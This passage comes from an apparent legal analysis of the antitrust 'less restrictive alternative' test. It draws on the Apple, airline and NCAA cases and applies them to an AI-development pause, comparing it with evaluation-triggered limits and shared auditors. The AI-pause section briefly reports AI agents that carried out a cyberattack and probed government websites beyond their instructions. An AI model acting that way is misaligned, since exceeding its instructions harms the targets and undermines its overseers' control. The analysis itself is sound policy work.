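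Epic might have done better with a complete proposal specifying who would review apps, how long reviews would take and what fee developers would pay. A similar arrangement later emerged in the European Union, where the law has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones since March 2024. Apple responded with a form of notarization that includes human review, and with new fees. It maintains that the arrangement exposes its users to more risk. A future plaintiff could test that claim against several years of experience, which Epic could not do at its 2021 trial.

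*Epic* and *O'Bannon* also show that the trial matters a great deal, because whether an alternative would work is a question of fact that the loser usually can't reopen on appeal. The two judges who overturned the finding about $5,000 in *O'Bannon* were an exception. If *Buist* goes to trial, jurors might have to decide whether a narrower AI agreement would have kept people just as safe.

### American Airlines and its two partners

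The plaintiffs in the airline case had a more useful comparison, because one of the defendants already had a narrower arrangement with another partner. In 2020 American Airlines and JetBlue formed the Northeast Alliance and began operating much like a single airline on most of their routes in and out of Boston and New York. Judge Kayatta (2024) writes in *United States v. American Airlines Group Inc* that the airlines planned their schedules together, pooled their airport gates and slots (permissions to take off or land at a particular time), and shared revenue so that neither would care whose plane a passenger took. In at least thirteen markets served from New York's LaGuardia airport, they assigned the route to one airline and the other left.

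The US Justice Department and several states sued. After a month-long trial in 2022, the judge found that the alliance had reduced service and choice, and he rejected nearly all of the benefits the airlines claimed. He thought they had proved, at most, that frequent flyers gained from being able to earn and spend miles on both airlines, a benefit he considered tiny compared with the harm. The airlines had therefore lost before the court reached less restrictive alternatives, which the judge discussed only briefly.

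The trial judge found a less restrictive alternative in American's West Coast partnership with Alaska Airlines, which American had announced five months before its alliance with JetBlue. American and Alaska sold seats on each other's flights and shared some revenue, up to a cap, but they did not coordinate capacity or schedules, or decide between them who would fly a route that both served. American described this partnership as a success, and it was still operating when the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, ruled in November 2024. The judge thought a similar deal with JetBlue would have been enough, perhaps with a lease of some of American's underused slots in New York. American and JetBlue had been negotiating such a lease before they decided on a bigger deal. American's witnesses testified that they preferred the alliance, but the judge answered that this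 did not make the narrower deal unworkable.

The First Circuit affirmed. Judge Kayatta held that the airlines had failed to prove their claimed benefits, and added that the finding about the Alaska partnership was "undisturbed on appeal". American had barely challenged that finding. It mainly argued that the trial judge should have accepted more of its claimed benefits at the second step, which might have made the Alaska model look inadequate at the third. Kayatta also quoted guidelines, since withdrawn, under which the federal antitrust agencies looked for "practical, significantly less restrictive means".

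The comparison with Alaska was imperfect because American and Alaska had hardly competed and their networks complemented each other, while American and JetBlue had been rivals on 29 nonstop routes. A partnership that worked for two airlines with different routes might do less for two with many of the same ones. The difference did not matter much, because the only benefit left was a more flexible loyalty program, and airlines often share those without planning their schedules together. If American had proved that joint scheduling gave passengers much better connections, the Alaska partnership would have been poor evidence, since it had no joint scheduling.

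The airline alliance is the case in this section most like an AI pause, because the companies agreed on how much to offer the public. Developers who tested one another's models but made their own training decisions would be more like American and Alaska.

### College sports since *Alston*

College athletes have brought many more cases since 2021, mostly over eligibility rules rather than limits on pay. They have often won before trial judges but have usually lost on appeal, for reasons unrelated to less restrictive alternatives.

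In *Ohio v. NCAA*, several states sued in West Virginia in 2023 over a rule that generally made athletes sit out a year if they transferred between colleges more than once. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper, the judge temporarily blocked the rule, then turned that order into a preliminary injunction, which lasts until a case ends. The federal government joined the states and argued that the rule had no legitimate justification and that less restrictive alternatives were available, according to a 2025 decision by the same court, the Northern District of West Virginia. The NCAA settled in 2024, so no appeals court ruled on either argument.

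Also in 2024, a federal judge in Tennessee blocked the NCAA's ban on negotiating endorsement deals with recruits before they enrolled. Troutman Pepper (2024) reports that he found the NCAA's justifications unpersuasive, partly because it had not explained why the timing of a deal would destroy amateurism. He added that even if he accepted the justifications, less restrictive means could achieve the same goals.

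Most of the later cases challenged the Five-Year Rule, which gave athletes five years to play four seasons and counted seasons at junior colleges, two-year schools outside the NCAA. Diego Pavia, a Vanderbilt University quarterback who had started at a junior college, won an injunction from the Middle District of Tennessee in *Pavia v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2024). The opinion has a separate section on less restrictive alternatives. The NCAA appealed but gave Pavia a waiver that let him play in 2025. The Sixth Circuit therefore dismissed the appeal as moot in *Diego Pavia v. NCAA* and did not review what the trial judge had said about alternatives.

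Two judges in Nevada also ruled for former junior-college players. The District of Nevada judge in *Braham v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2025) found that the NCAA had no procompetitive justification and that, even if it had one, less restrictive means could achieve it. The judge in *Martinson v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2026) granted another player a preliminary injunction in March, calling his case one of a "multitude" across the country. The National Law Review describes one such injunction in which the judge faulted the NCAA for lacking evidence and for its earlier inconsistent statements before turning to less restrictive alternatives.

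Appeals courts have been less receptive. Nyzier Fourqurean, a football player at the University of Wisconsin, won an injunction, but a divided Seventh Circuit reversed it in July 2025. Judge St. Eve (2025), writing for the majority in *Nyzier Fourqurean v. NCAA*, held that he had neither adequately defined the relevant market nor shown that keeping him out would harm competition (Bloomberg Law, *NCAA Wins Reversal in Antitrust Challenge to Eligibility Rules*, 2025). In November the Third Circuit ruled in the case of Jett Elad, who played for Rutgers University. Santoni (2025), in *3rd Circ. Restores NCAA Junior-College Eligibility Rule*, reports that the court agreed with Elad that the junior-college rule was commercial and therefore subject to antitrust law, but sent the case back for him to define the market for his labor.

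In April 2026 the Fourth Circuit threw out an injunction for four West Virginia University players. *4th Circ. Kills NCAA Eligibility Injunction Over Wrong Analysis* (Clough, 2026) reports that the trial judge, who had also heard *Ohio v. NCAA*, had taken a "quick look" where the law required the full rule of reason. The appeals court said that he had "improperly reduced the Players' burden of proof" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *NCAA Prevails in Appeal of Football Players' Eligibility Lawsuit*, 2026).

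The largest case followed in 2026. In June the NCAA adopted a new rule that let athletes play five seasons in five years, but excluded those who had started in 2022 and already played four. Steptoe's *Court Enjoins NCAA's Five-for-Five Eligibility Rule* (2026) explains that the NCAA feared "roster chaos" if they all came back. Brock Wisne, a basketball player at the University of Northern Colorado, sued with other athletes. On July 31 Judge Charlotte Sweeney ordered the NCAA to let all the excluded athletes play, potentially many thousands by the NCAA's estimate. She found no valid justification for excluding them, and found that even if there were one, the NCAA had substantially less restrictive alternatives, including waivers.

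FootballScoop's *Latest court ruling puts Class of 2022 athletes back in limbo* (2026) reported that the Tenth Circuit suspended her order after three weeks. The court reversed it in November. According to Law360's *10th Circ. Lifts Block On New NCAA Eligibility Rule*, she had erred by defining the market as all Division I athletics in the United States. A quarterback and a swimmer, for example, do not compete for the same place on a team. ABC News' *Federal appeals court hands NCAA a victory in struggle for five-year eligibility* (2026) reports that dozens of similar suits nevertheless continued in state courts.

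| Case | What the trial judge said about alternatives | How the case or appeal ended |
|---|---|---|
| *Ohio* | The federal government argued that alternatives existed | Settlement |
| *Pavia* | Discussed them in a separate section | Moot after a waiver |
| *Braham* | Available, if the NCAA had any justification | No appellate ruling on alternatives |
| *Fourqurean* | Not the issue on appeal | Player lost on market definition and harm |
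| *Elad* | Not the issue on appeal | Player must define the labor market |
| West Virginia players | Not the issue on appeal | Injunction overturned for using a quick look |
| *Wisne* | Available, including waivers | Injunction reversed on market definition |

Alternatives did not decide any of these appeals. Trial judges mostly discussed them as a second reason for a result they had already reached, and did so early in the case, without the evidence a full trial would have produced.

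The waivers in *Wisne* show how much such a finding can leave out. If the NCAA worried that thousands of returning players would disrupt team rosters, giving all of them waivers would not prevent that. Giving waivers to only a few would protect the rosters but leave most of the athletes unable to play. A workable proposal would have to specify who qualified, how many people that was, and how quickly the NCAA could decide. Sweeney may have had good reason to reject the NCAA's fear about rosters, in which case these details did not matter. But if the fear was well founded, waivers would have been a weak alternative without them.

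The reversals should also worry the *Buist* subscribers, who could design an excellent narrower agreement for the AI companies and still lose because they defined the market for AI services badly.

### What persuaded the judges

The most effective evidence was usually something the defendant had already done. The NCAA's president had no objection to larger scholarships, and American was happy with its Alaska partnership. Defendants find it hard to call an arrangement unworkable while they are using it. But the arrangement also has to serve the benefit at issue, and Apple's practice on the Mac did not, because Apple had a plausible reason to want more security on phones.

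A rival's conduct can also help a plaintiff prove that an alternative exists. In the airline case, the trial judge noted that Delta and United already offered broad networks without such an alliance, so American and JetBlue had not created a product that could exist only through joint planning. In *Epic*, however, a rival's looser rules helped the defendant, because the court valued the choice between Android's open system and Apple's closed one. A plaintiff who cites a rival should therefore find out whether customers value the difference between the two companies.

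Expert models helped less than one might expect. The airlines called four experts, and the judge entirely rejected the opinions of three because, as Kayatta explains, they behaved like advocates for the airlines and based much of their testimony on faulty assumptions. One model had credited the alliance with growth that the airlines could have pursued without it. The judge accepted the government's modelling only as a sign that fares would come under upward pressure. A model of an alternative has to compare it with the actual restraint, and the survey in *O'Bannon* failed because it did not. It also helps to have real-world results to check the model against, as the *Alston* economist did.

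The value of internal documents as evidence depended on why they were written. American offered company slide decks to prove the alliance's success, but the judge gave them little weight because they contained claims without reliable sources. One was a sales presentation for customers. He learned more from the airlines' long-range plans. In June 2020, JetBlue was already planning to fly more from New York's Kennedy airport with slots leased from American, which suggested it could have achieved much of the growth without the alliance.

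A plaintiff challenging an AI pause would look for similar evidence. She could cite Anthropic's unilateral decision to give evaluators access, or the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 while both kept training. She would also ask for internal messages in which a developer considered a narrower agreement and explained why it chose a broader one. A record of results would be hardest to find, because frontier developers have not yet jointly operated an evaluation-triggered limit whose performance anyone could measure. She would have to rely on tests of individual models and experts' predictions, and the developers would respond that the Ninth Circuit rejected the $5,000 payments in O'Bannon because the evidence for them was too thin.

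## When the narrower option is also less effective

A plaintiff's alternative usually leaves the defendants somewhat worse off. If the battery makers' hiring ban may cover only the 60 people in their laboratory, one firm might still hire an engineer from the building next door who has learned a good deal about the project from conversations. That case is easy because the narrower ban is much better for the engineers and only slightly worse for the research. When the loss is large, a court has to decide how much of a benefit to give up for more competition, and judges have mostly tried to avoid that question.

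### Comparing two options with four numbers

A restraint with benefit B and harm H, both measured against having no restraint, has a net value of B − H. An alternative with benefit b and harm h has a net value of b − h. The alternative is better whenever H − h is larger than B − b, meaning that the harm it avoids is greater than the benefit it gives up.

A court doesn't need this sum if b is about equal to B and h is well below H. Hemphill (2016), in *Less Restrictive Alternatives in Antitrust Law*, calls an alternative "dominant" if it restrains less and works at least as well. His example is ASCAP, an association of songwriters and publishers that sells radio stations a single license covering a huge catalog of songs. Songwriters once gave ASCAP exclusive rights, so a station could not bargain with them individually. Under pressure from the Justice Department, ASCAP switched to non-exclusive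 rights, so it could still sell the same license and songwriters could also compete on price.

Suppose the battery makers' hiring ban produces research worth $100 million and costs the engineers $60 million in pay, and the court is willing to weigh one against the other. The ban then has a net benefit of $40 million. A narrower ban, covering only engineers who design cells, would produce research worth $98 million and cost $20 million in pay. It would give up $2 million in research to save $40 million in pay, so the broad ban fails, and the court never has to decide how much research would justify a given loss of pay.

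The engineer might instead propose a ban that covers everyone but ends much sooner. Some of the laboratory's best people would leave before the work was finished, so b would be only 70, while h would again be 20. Because this ban loses 30 percent of the benefit, it is not "virtually as effective". In the Ninth Circuit the engineer would therefore fail at the third step, even though her proposal has a net benefit of 50 and the existing ban has one of only 40.

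The table shows what a court would decide if it used only the third step, if it weighed only the restraint's own benefit and harm, or if it compared the harm avoided with the benefit lost. The third step here is the Ninth Circuit's version.

| Restraint | Alternative | Third step alone | Restraint's own benefit and harm | Harm avoided and benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 100, H = 60 | b = 98, h = 20 | Restraint fails | Restraint stands | Fails: avoids 40, loses 2 |
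| B = 100, H = 60 | b = 70, h = 20 | Restraint stands | Restraint stands | Fails: avoids 40, loses 30 |
| B = 100, H = 60 | b = 70, h = 40 | Restraint stands | Restraint stands | Stands: avoids 20, loses 30 |
| B = 100, H = 140 | b = 70, h = 20 | Restraint stands | Restraint fails | Fails: avoids 120, loses 30 |

Neither of the simpler methods is reliable. If a court looked only at the restraint's own effects, it would let the firms impose an extra $40 million in costs on their engineers to gain $2 million of research. A court that stopped at the third step would uphold a ban whose harm (140) exceeded its benefit (100), because nobody had found another way to get nearly all of that benefit.

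### Why judges rarely have the numbers

Real cases almost never produce figures like these. One reason, Hemphill explains, is that each side's economist usually denies there is anything to weigh. The engineer's expert would testify that B is close to zero, and the firms' expert would say the same of H. Neither wants to tell the judge how B and H would compare if the other side were right. Effects on innovation are often in dispute and are especially hard to measure.

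Judges also doubt that they can compare such different things. In a case about state regulation of business, Justice Antonin Scalia likened the task to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

Carrier and Sagers argued in *Alston* for a rule that would reduce this problem. Under their rule, only an improvement in price, quality or output can excuse a restraint, and consumer demand is the measure of that improvement. Suppose food distributors agree to stop selling products made with high-fructose corn syrup. According to Carrier and Sagers, the distributors could not defend the agreement by saying that the syrup is unhealthy. They could only try to prove that customers would pay more, or buy more, because it was gone. This puts B and b in dollars, at least in principle, but partly by excluding things such as benefits to people who are not customers. It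 also doesn't settle how much a fan's enjoyment should count against an athlete's lost pay.

Rough estimates can be enough when the alternative is nearly as effective. In the battery example, the true value of b could be 61 instead of 98, and the ban limited to cell designers would still be better than the broad one. The shorter ban has much less room for error. If its b were 59 instead of 70, the firms would have been right to reject it. This difference gives courts a good practical reason to insist on close to equal effectiveness, even though doing so sometimes protects the worse of two arrangements.

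How closely an alternative must match the original restraint's benefits remains unclear, and no court has set a percentage. Hemphill found that some courts ask for the "same" benefits and others for "comparable" ones, the word the Third Circuit used in the case about student aid at the Ivy League and MIT. He would let courts accept a less effective alternative when the harm it avoids outweighs the benefit it loses, and he thinks the case for this is strongest when the alternative is nearly as effective and much less restrictive.

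### Courts that accepted a weaker alternative

According to Hemphill, courts already accept less effective alternatives but often don't admit it. His main example is a hospital system's purchase of a doctors' group in Nampa, Idaho, which put 80 percent of the town's primary care doctors in one organization. The trial judge expected the purchase to raise prices but also to give patients better-coordinated care. He ruled against it anyway, because he thought a network of independent doctors linked by contracts could have the same effect. But earlier, looser collaborations had failed, and when the plaintiffs' own expert was asked whether a looser affiliation would work equally well, he or she said this was not yet known.

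In 1936 IBM defended a rule that customers who leased its tabulating machines had to use its punch cards, saying that poor cards could damage the machines. The Supreme Court said IBM could instead publish specifications and warn customers about bad cards. This alternative was less restrictive but probably less effective, since some customers would have ignored the warnings. In *Maricopa*, where doctors had agreed on maximum fees, the Court suggested that insurers could set the maximums instead, though it conceded that doctors might do it more efficiently.

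Hemphill calls this "balancing in disguise". He thinks these courts were giving up some benefit to avoid a greater harm, and that they would do it better in the open, where the parties could offer evidence on the tradeoff and an appeals court could check it. The cases fit his account but don't prove it. In Nampa the hospital system had to prove that no alternative would work, as defendants in merger cases usually do. It lost because nobody knew whether contracts would work, and Hemphill thinks the burden probably decided the case. The other two examples are also weak guides to the third step, because *Maricopa* was a per se case and the Court has long been unusually hard on sellers who tie two products together. A section 1 plaintiff today must prove that an alternative would work, so it could not win on the same uncertainty.

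### Weighing after the third step

If the plaintiff has no good alternative, a court could still ask whether the restraint does more harm than good. This test compares B with H, so the hiring ban with a benefit of 100 and a harm of 140 would fail. Courts rarely reach this step. In surveys that Hemphill cites, Michael Carrier found that courts weighed harm against benefit in less than 5 percent of rule-of-reason judgments, and in 2 percent of a later group. He didn't count rulings that sent a case on to trial, so he probably missed some weighing.

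Courts have also disagreed about whether weighing harms against benefits is part of the test. In *O'Bannon*, the Ninth Circuit stopped after the third step. Hemphill thought this left a serious gap, because once the NCAA had raised its scholarship cap, a new group of athletes could show enormous harm and only a small benefit to fans and still lose unless they found an alternative that worked equally well.

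The Ninth Circuit returned to the question in *Epic v. Apple*. Epic had failed to prove an alternative to Apple's rules for its App Store, but argued that the trial judge should still have weighed the rules' harm against their benefits. The US government and 34 state attorneys general agreed. Former Federal Antitrust Enforcers (2022) took Apple's side, arguing that this weighing, a fourth step, contradicted precedent and that nobody could do it in this case.

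The Ninth Circuit agreed with Epic that a court must weigh a practice's harms against its benefits even when the plaintiff fails to prove a less restrictive alternative. It held that it was bound by its own 2001 decision about caesarean sections, which had done that weighing in one sentence. The judges said they were "skeptical" that the step was wise, and no one had explained what it involved beyond the government's description of it as a "qualitative assessment of whether the harms or benefits predominate". In most cases, they wrote, a trial judge would need only to confirm briefly that a practice with no less restrictive alternative is not harmful on balance. They also excused the trial judge in Epic's case for omitting the step, because the judge had written that the benefits of Apple's rules offset the harms.

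In a brief supporting a rehearing, the Utah Attorney General (2023) and other states objected to how the panel excused the missing weighing step. The American Antitrust Institute thought the court was treating the step as a formality. The Supreme Court has neither required the step nor ruled it out.

The Ninth Circuit had doubts because it thought that if a restraint did great harm for a trivial benefit, a court would probably find the benefit to be a pretext at the second step or find a good alternative at the third. That is often true, and it describes much of what happened in *Alston*. But a small benefit can be real and hard to get in any other way. Suppose the hiring ban produced research worth only $10 million, still cost engineers $60 million, and no narrower ban would save more than half of the research. The firms would pass the second and third steps, and only a judge who seriously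 weighed the harm against the benefit at the end would stop them. The *Buist* subscribers can ask for that weighing if their alternative to an AI slowdown fails, but they shouldn't expect much from it.

### Should a restraint that does more good than harm ever fail?

Feldman (2009), in *Misuse of the Less Restrictive Alternative Inquiry in Rule of Reason Analysis*, raises the opposite objection to the third step, that courts can use it to condemn an agreement that leaves people better off, such as the battery makers' ban, with a benefit of 100 and a harm of 60. He argues that antitrust law should deter agreements that do more harm than good, and that judges who look for a better agreement have become regulators of useful business decisions. Critics had compared the older rule of reason to searching for a needle in a haystack, and Feldman says that courts now have to find the sharpest needle.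 In a later article, he complains that the search for alternatives has pushed aside the question of a restraint's overall effect.

In 2009 he argued, in part, that the appeals courts had added this step without the Supreme Court's approval. The Court has since included the step in its own statement of the test, in *American Express* and *Alston*, so that argument is out of date, but his objection in principle doesn't depend on it.

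Hemphill answers with an analogy to surgery. If a surgeon saves a patient's life but carelessly maims him, it is no defense that the patient would have died without the operation, because a little more care would have produced a much better result. Hemphill also worries that if a project's benefits only had to match its harms, two firms with a joint project worth $100 million could add restrictions that cost their workers $99 million, keep the savings, and still pass the test.

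This reply is strong when the useful and harmful parts of an agreement are easy to separate, as with a hiring ban that covers people who have never seen the laboratory. It is less persuasive when the plaintiff wants a different design with a different mix of strengths. A judge who replaces the five-year ban with a shorter one, based on a guess that b is 70, is doing much of what Feldman fears.

Feldman would keep alternatives only as evidence of intent, which a court would treat as one factor in judging the restraint's effects. If a firm could easily have achieved its aim with less harm, it may have wanted the harm. Hemphill accepts a version of this, but he thinks a court can learn little from intent alone, since almost any firm gains from less competition. He would ask whether the narrower option would have earned the defendant just as much from legitimate sources. The battery makers could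 have protected the laboratory just as cheaply with the narrow ban, so their choice of the broad one suggests that they expected to save on wages. That helps prove the harm at the first step. If the narrow ban had been expensive to enforce, the firms would have an innocent explanation and the inference would fail.

However, a narrower alternative does little to show that the claimed benefit is fake, because a firm can want both a real benefit and the harm. Hemphill suggests asking instead why the defendant didn't do more. In 2008 the internet provider Comcast said it had slowed certain file-sharing programs to relieve congestion. The Federal Communications Commission noted that customers who used just as much capacity in other ways were unaffected. If congestion had been the real problem, Comcast would have limited them too.

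### When a higher price is not a harm

Both of those writers assume that a restraint can have a harm and a benefit at the same time. In *Requiem for a Lightweight*, Meese argues that the search for less restrictive alternatives rests on a "dubious" assumption that the two always go together. Some restraints fix a market that was working badly, and prices may rise as a result. The van line's agents, for example, had been using its equipment and training without paying. If stopping them led the company to spend more on training, customers might pay $200 more for a move and find fewer broken plates. A court that treated the $200 as harm would look for a less restrictive policy when there was no harm to reduce.

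Meese's objection is sound, but it concerns how courts measure H. If H is actually zero, the plaintiff should lose at the first step, and the court should never reach the third. *American Express* made that outcome more likely, at least for vertical restraints, because the Court held that higher merchant fees alone did not prove harm. The objection also has little to do with cases like *Alston*, where the NCAA accepted that its rules held down pay. It matters most where judges presume harm because competitors have agreed on a price or a limit.

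In an earlier article that Hemphill quotes, Meese complained that many of the alternatives courts and scholars propose are less effective, more expensive to run, or both, and concluded that the test is flawed. Hemphill agrees that most are less effective, but concludes that courts should openly weigh the loss of effectiveness.

### Trivial improvements, hindsight and abandoned projects

Suppose the engineer found a version of the ban with the same benefit of 100 and a harm of 58 instead of 60. This version is better and involves no tradeoff, but under *Alston* a difference of 2 in 60 is too small to count. Otherwise a company would have to examine every clause of every joint project for small improvements that a plaintiff might find later.

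Hindsight is harder to control, and it can make a sensible choice look foolish at trial. When the battery makers wrote their agreement, they may have thought that a shorter ban was equally likely to work perfectly (b = 100) or to wreck the laboratory (b = 0). Its expected benefit would then have been 50, or 30 after subtracting a harm of 20, so they chose the longer ban, from which they expected 40. Five years later, other laboratories have done well with short bans, and the engineer can argue that b was 100 all along.

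Technology can have the same effect. In the 1970s the television network CBS wanted to pay ASCAP only for the songs it used, and one Supreme Court justice thought this was a workable alternative to the blanket license. A lower court soon found that checking each use was too difficult. Hemphill notes that companies now routinely track and price individual uses, so a plaintiff would have a better case today. Courts could fairly hold ASCAP to the new option from now on, but not make it pay damages for failing to use it in 1979. Hemphill would also limit plaintiffs to practical alternatives, preferably ones a firm has already tried in similar circumstances. By that standard, he thinks, the trial judge in *O'Bannon* was wrong to accept the deferred payments to athletes, which were ingenious but untested.

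Firms may also respond to a ruling by giving up the project. If the court strikes down the five-year ban and the battery makers close the laboratory rather than accept a shorter ban, the result is worth zero, compared with 40 under the five-year ban and 50 under the shorter one. Hemphill would therefore count an alternative only if the defendants would prefer it to doing nothing, and he would have the plaintiff offer evidence of that preference. He admits that nobody knows how often this problem arises.

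The larger fear, which Arthur shares with the Court, is that firms will never start such projects. Carrier and Sagers gave the Court a count of cases that suggests this danger is modest, because most plaintiffs lose before anyone has to consider an alternative. But a company deciding whether to share a laboratory also considers the cost of a long lawsuit and the possibility of triple damages, and a count of decided cases leaves out projects that companies dropped on their lawyers' advice.

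Any defendant can claim that it would have rejected a narrower agreement, and defendants have an obvious reason to exaggerate. An AI developer defending a broad pause would probably make the same claim.

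## Comparing a blanket halt with limits triggered by evaluations

Suppose a judge reviews a six-month halt under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, the plaintiffs prove that the halt harms competition, and the developers defending it prove a safety benefit that antitrust law recognizes. The plaintiffs must then propose a less restrictive alternative, and the obvious one is a limit triggered by evaluations.

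The fullest plan for limits triggered by evaluations is *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. They designed the scheme to make AI development safer, not for use in a lawsuit, so a plaintiff would have to adapt it.

### Alaga and Schuett's scheme

The scheme has five stages. First, someone tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Second, if a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and limits customers' access to similar models already on sale. The developer also stops publishing related research, so nobody else can quickly build a model with the same ability. Third, the other developers learn of the failure from the developer, a public announcement or an outside body, and take the same steps with their own similar models. Fourth, during the pause,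 the first developer isolates the failed model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and adds safeguards. Fifth, work resumes when the safeguards meet a set threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest a stricter threshold for resuming than for stopping, so a model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed.

They leave two important terms undefined. One is failure: they want pauses to be rare, because stopping is so intrusive, but also want few dangerous models to get through. The other is similarity, which could depend on a model's design, size, training data or computing power. A plaintiff would have to define both terms; Epic lost to Apple with a smaller gap in its proposal.

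In some ways the scheme restrains competition more than a halt does. Developers who stop training can keep selling the models they have, whereas under the scheme one company's failed test could stop another company from serving its customers. A plaintiff could fix this by leaving existing products and published research out of her version. The developers could hardly object that this weakens the scheme, since their halt doesn't cover those things either.

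### Four versions and their legal risk

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get developers to stop. Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | Who makes developers stop | Who decides when work resumes | Felstead's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer | Little concern, because nobody has agreed to anything |
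| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together | Considerable risk of per se condemnation |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | An arguable case for the rule of reason, but the arrangement may still work like a joint limit on output |
| Legal duty | A regulator | The regulator | No violation, because the developers are obeying the law |

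Alaga and Schuett prefer every other version to voluntary pausing, and they think the law should eventually require developers to pause. A legal duty is therefore the best version for both safety and antitrust. But the plaintiffs can't offer it as a less restrictive alternative, because the developers can't pass a law.

For the near term, Alaga and Schuett favor the shared auditor. They suppose that separate contracts with an outside body would avoid the antitrust problem, but note that they are not antitrust experts. Felstead is less optimistic, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) supports him. A Texas cinema operator had sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose restrictions on competing cinemas. The Court found a conspiracy without direct evidence that the distributors had dealt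 with one another, because each knew that the plan needed the others' participation and went along with it. Alaga and Schuett expect that developers might accept a shared auditor only if their main competitors do too, and a plaintiff would quote that as evidence of a common plan.

They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could make pausing a condition of membership. That would probably not help under antitrust law, because the engineers' ban on discussing fees was a rule of their professional society and the Supreme Court still struck it down.

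Another difficulty is that Felstead's argument for the rule of reason relies partly on the auditor having no discretion. Alaga and Schuett think that whoever decides when work can resume will probably need some discretion, because judging safeguards involves technical and organizational questions that can't be settled by a single score. An auditor might be able to start a pause by applying a fixed rule but would find it much harder to end one that way.

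### Could each developer simply stop by itself?

Voluntary pausing is the least restrictive version, and the *Buist* plaintiffs would presumably propose it. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs argue that antitrust law forbids the "shortcut" of agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

They could point to OpenAI, which decided on its own to pause training in 2026. *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) reports a pause after an attack by AI agents. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports another in September, after agents searching federal websites went beyond their instructions. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI had in effect put an event-triggered limit on itself, with no fixed end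 date and no promise from any rival.

This evidence is weaker than the plaintiffs need. OpenAI was dealing with its own agents, whose behavior could have driven away customers and led to legal claims, so it had good reasons to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Its pauses don't show that a company would stop because a rival's model had failed a test. Anthropic has become less willing to pause alone. According to a newsletter from the law firm Cravath (2026), in February the company dropped its commitment to delay potentially dangerous work unilaterally if it believed it had no significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic also said, as Felstead recounts, that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a way to decide what should happen next.

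Both sides have a commercial interest in what they say about unilateral pauses, but the developers have the better evidence. If a company stops only when its own model misbehaves or when it is comfortably ahead, voluntary pauses won't cover the cases where the developers say they need an agreement. The plaintiffs would probably do better to propose a narrower agreement or shared tests as the less restrictive alternative.

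### Ways to narrow the halt

A plaintiff can narrow a halt by changing the activity it covers, what triggers it, how long it lasts, which companies it affects or who makes the decisions.

| Design | Activity covered | Trigger | Duration | Companies affected | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket halt | All training above a set size | A date | Six months | All parties | The developers, in advance |
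| Training limit | Further training of the failed model and similar ones | A failed test during training | Until an auditor confirms safeguards | Those with similar models | The auditor |
| Internal-use limit | A company's own use of the model, for example to build the next one | A failed test before internal use | Until an auditor confirms safeguards | Those with similar models | The auditor |
| Release limit | Sale or publication | A failed test before release | Until an auditor confirms safeguards | Those about to release a similar model | The auditor |
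| Common testing standard | None | None | None | None | Each developer |

A release limit interferes least with development, and the US government imposed something like it in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that two of Anthropic's models were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout and split it into restricted tiers. A plaintiff could cite this episode to show that experts can tell when two companies' models have similar capabilities, and that a company can restrict access to a model without withdrawing it. But officials acted under legal powers that a private auditor wouldn't have, and the episode doesn't show that the restrictions prevented any harm.

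Under a common testing standard, developers would use the same tests and publish the results, but each would decide for itself what to do about a failure. Such an agreement has an advantage under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and testing. Participants who notify the federal antitrust agencies can also limit their liability to actual rather than triple damages. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover jointly designed safety tests but would not protect a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict what the parties supply. It also excludes most agreements that restrict a member's other research.

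The weakness of a testing standard is that a developer can fail the test and carry on. If the tests catch 80 of every 100 dangerous models and developers act on three out of four failures, they halt only 60 of those models. Alaga and Schuett hope that published results would give outside researchers time to object before a release, but doubt that public pressure would outweigh money and prestige when the stakes are high.

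### A hypothetical with four developers

In a hypothetical example, developers A, B, C and D agree to stop all training above a set size for six months. The halt restricts 4 × 6 = 24 developer-months, where a developer-month is one developer stopping for one month.

The plaintiffs propose that all four keep training and let an auditor test their models. Over the same six months, one of A's models fails a test for help with biological weapons. A, B and C stop training for two months because their models are at the same capability level, while D continues because its models are weaker. The alternative stops training for 3 × 2 = 6 developer-months, 75 percent less than the halt.

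That is easily a substantial difference, but the calculation ignores market share and the alternative's open end date. If D is a minor competitor and A, B and C have 90 percent of subscribers, weighting by market share gives 6 months of lost competition for the halt and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 for the alternative, a reduction of 70 percent instead of 75. The open end date matters much more. If the auditor took eight months to approve the safeguards, the three developers would lose 24 developer-months, as many as under the halt. A plaintiff would therefore need evidence about how long fixes take, or would have to propose a maximum length.

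The count also leaves out why a company might want its rivals to stop. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading developer could dishonestly trigger a pause to delay competitors, and that a developer that is behind might want one in order to catch up. They recommend transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers. An independent auditor would help too, but a company that learned how to trigger a pause could still use one to limit its rivals' output, an option it wouldn't have under a fixed halt. On the other hand, the companies can choose when a fixed halt begins, and they would lose less by stopping just after releasing new models than just before.

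### Is catching 80 percent enough?

If the tests caught 80 percent of dangerous models, the alternative would not necessarily provide 80 percent of the halt's benefit. The share it provides would also depend on what would happen with no agreement, what the halt itself misses, and when the court measures the result.

The table shows how many of every 100 dangerous models each arrangement would keep from going ahead without safeguards. The last column is the tests' total divided by the halt's, after subtracting from both the models that developers would stop even without an agreement.

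| Assumptions | No agreement | Halt | Tests | Tests' benefit as a share of the halt's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
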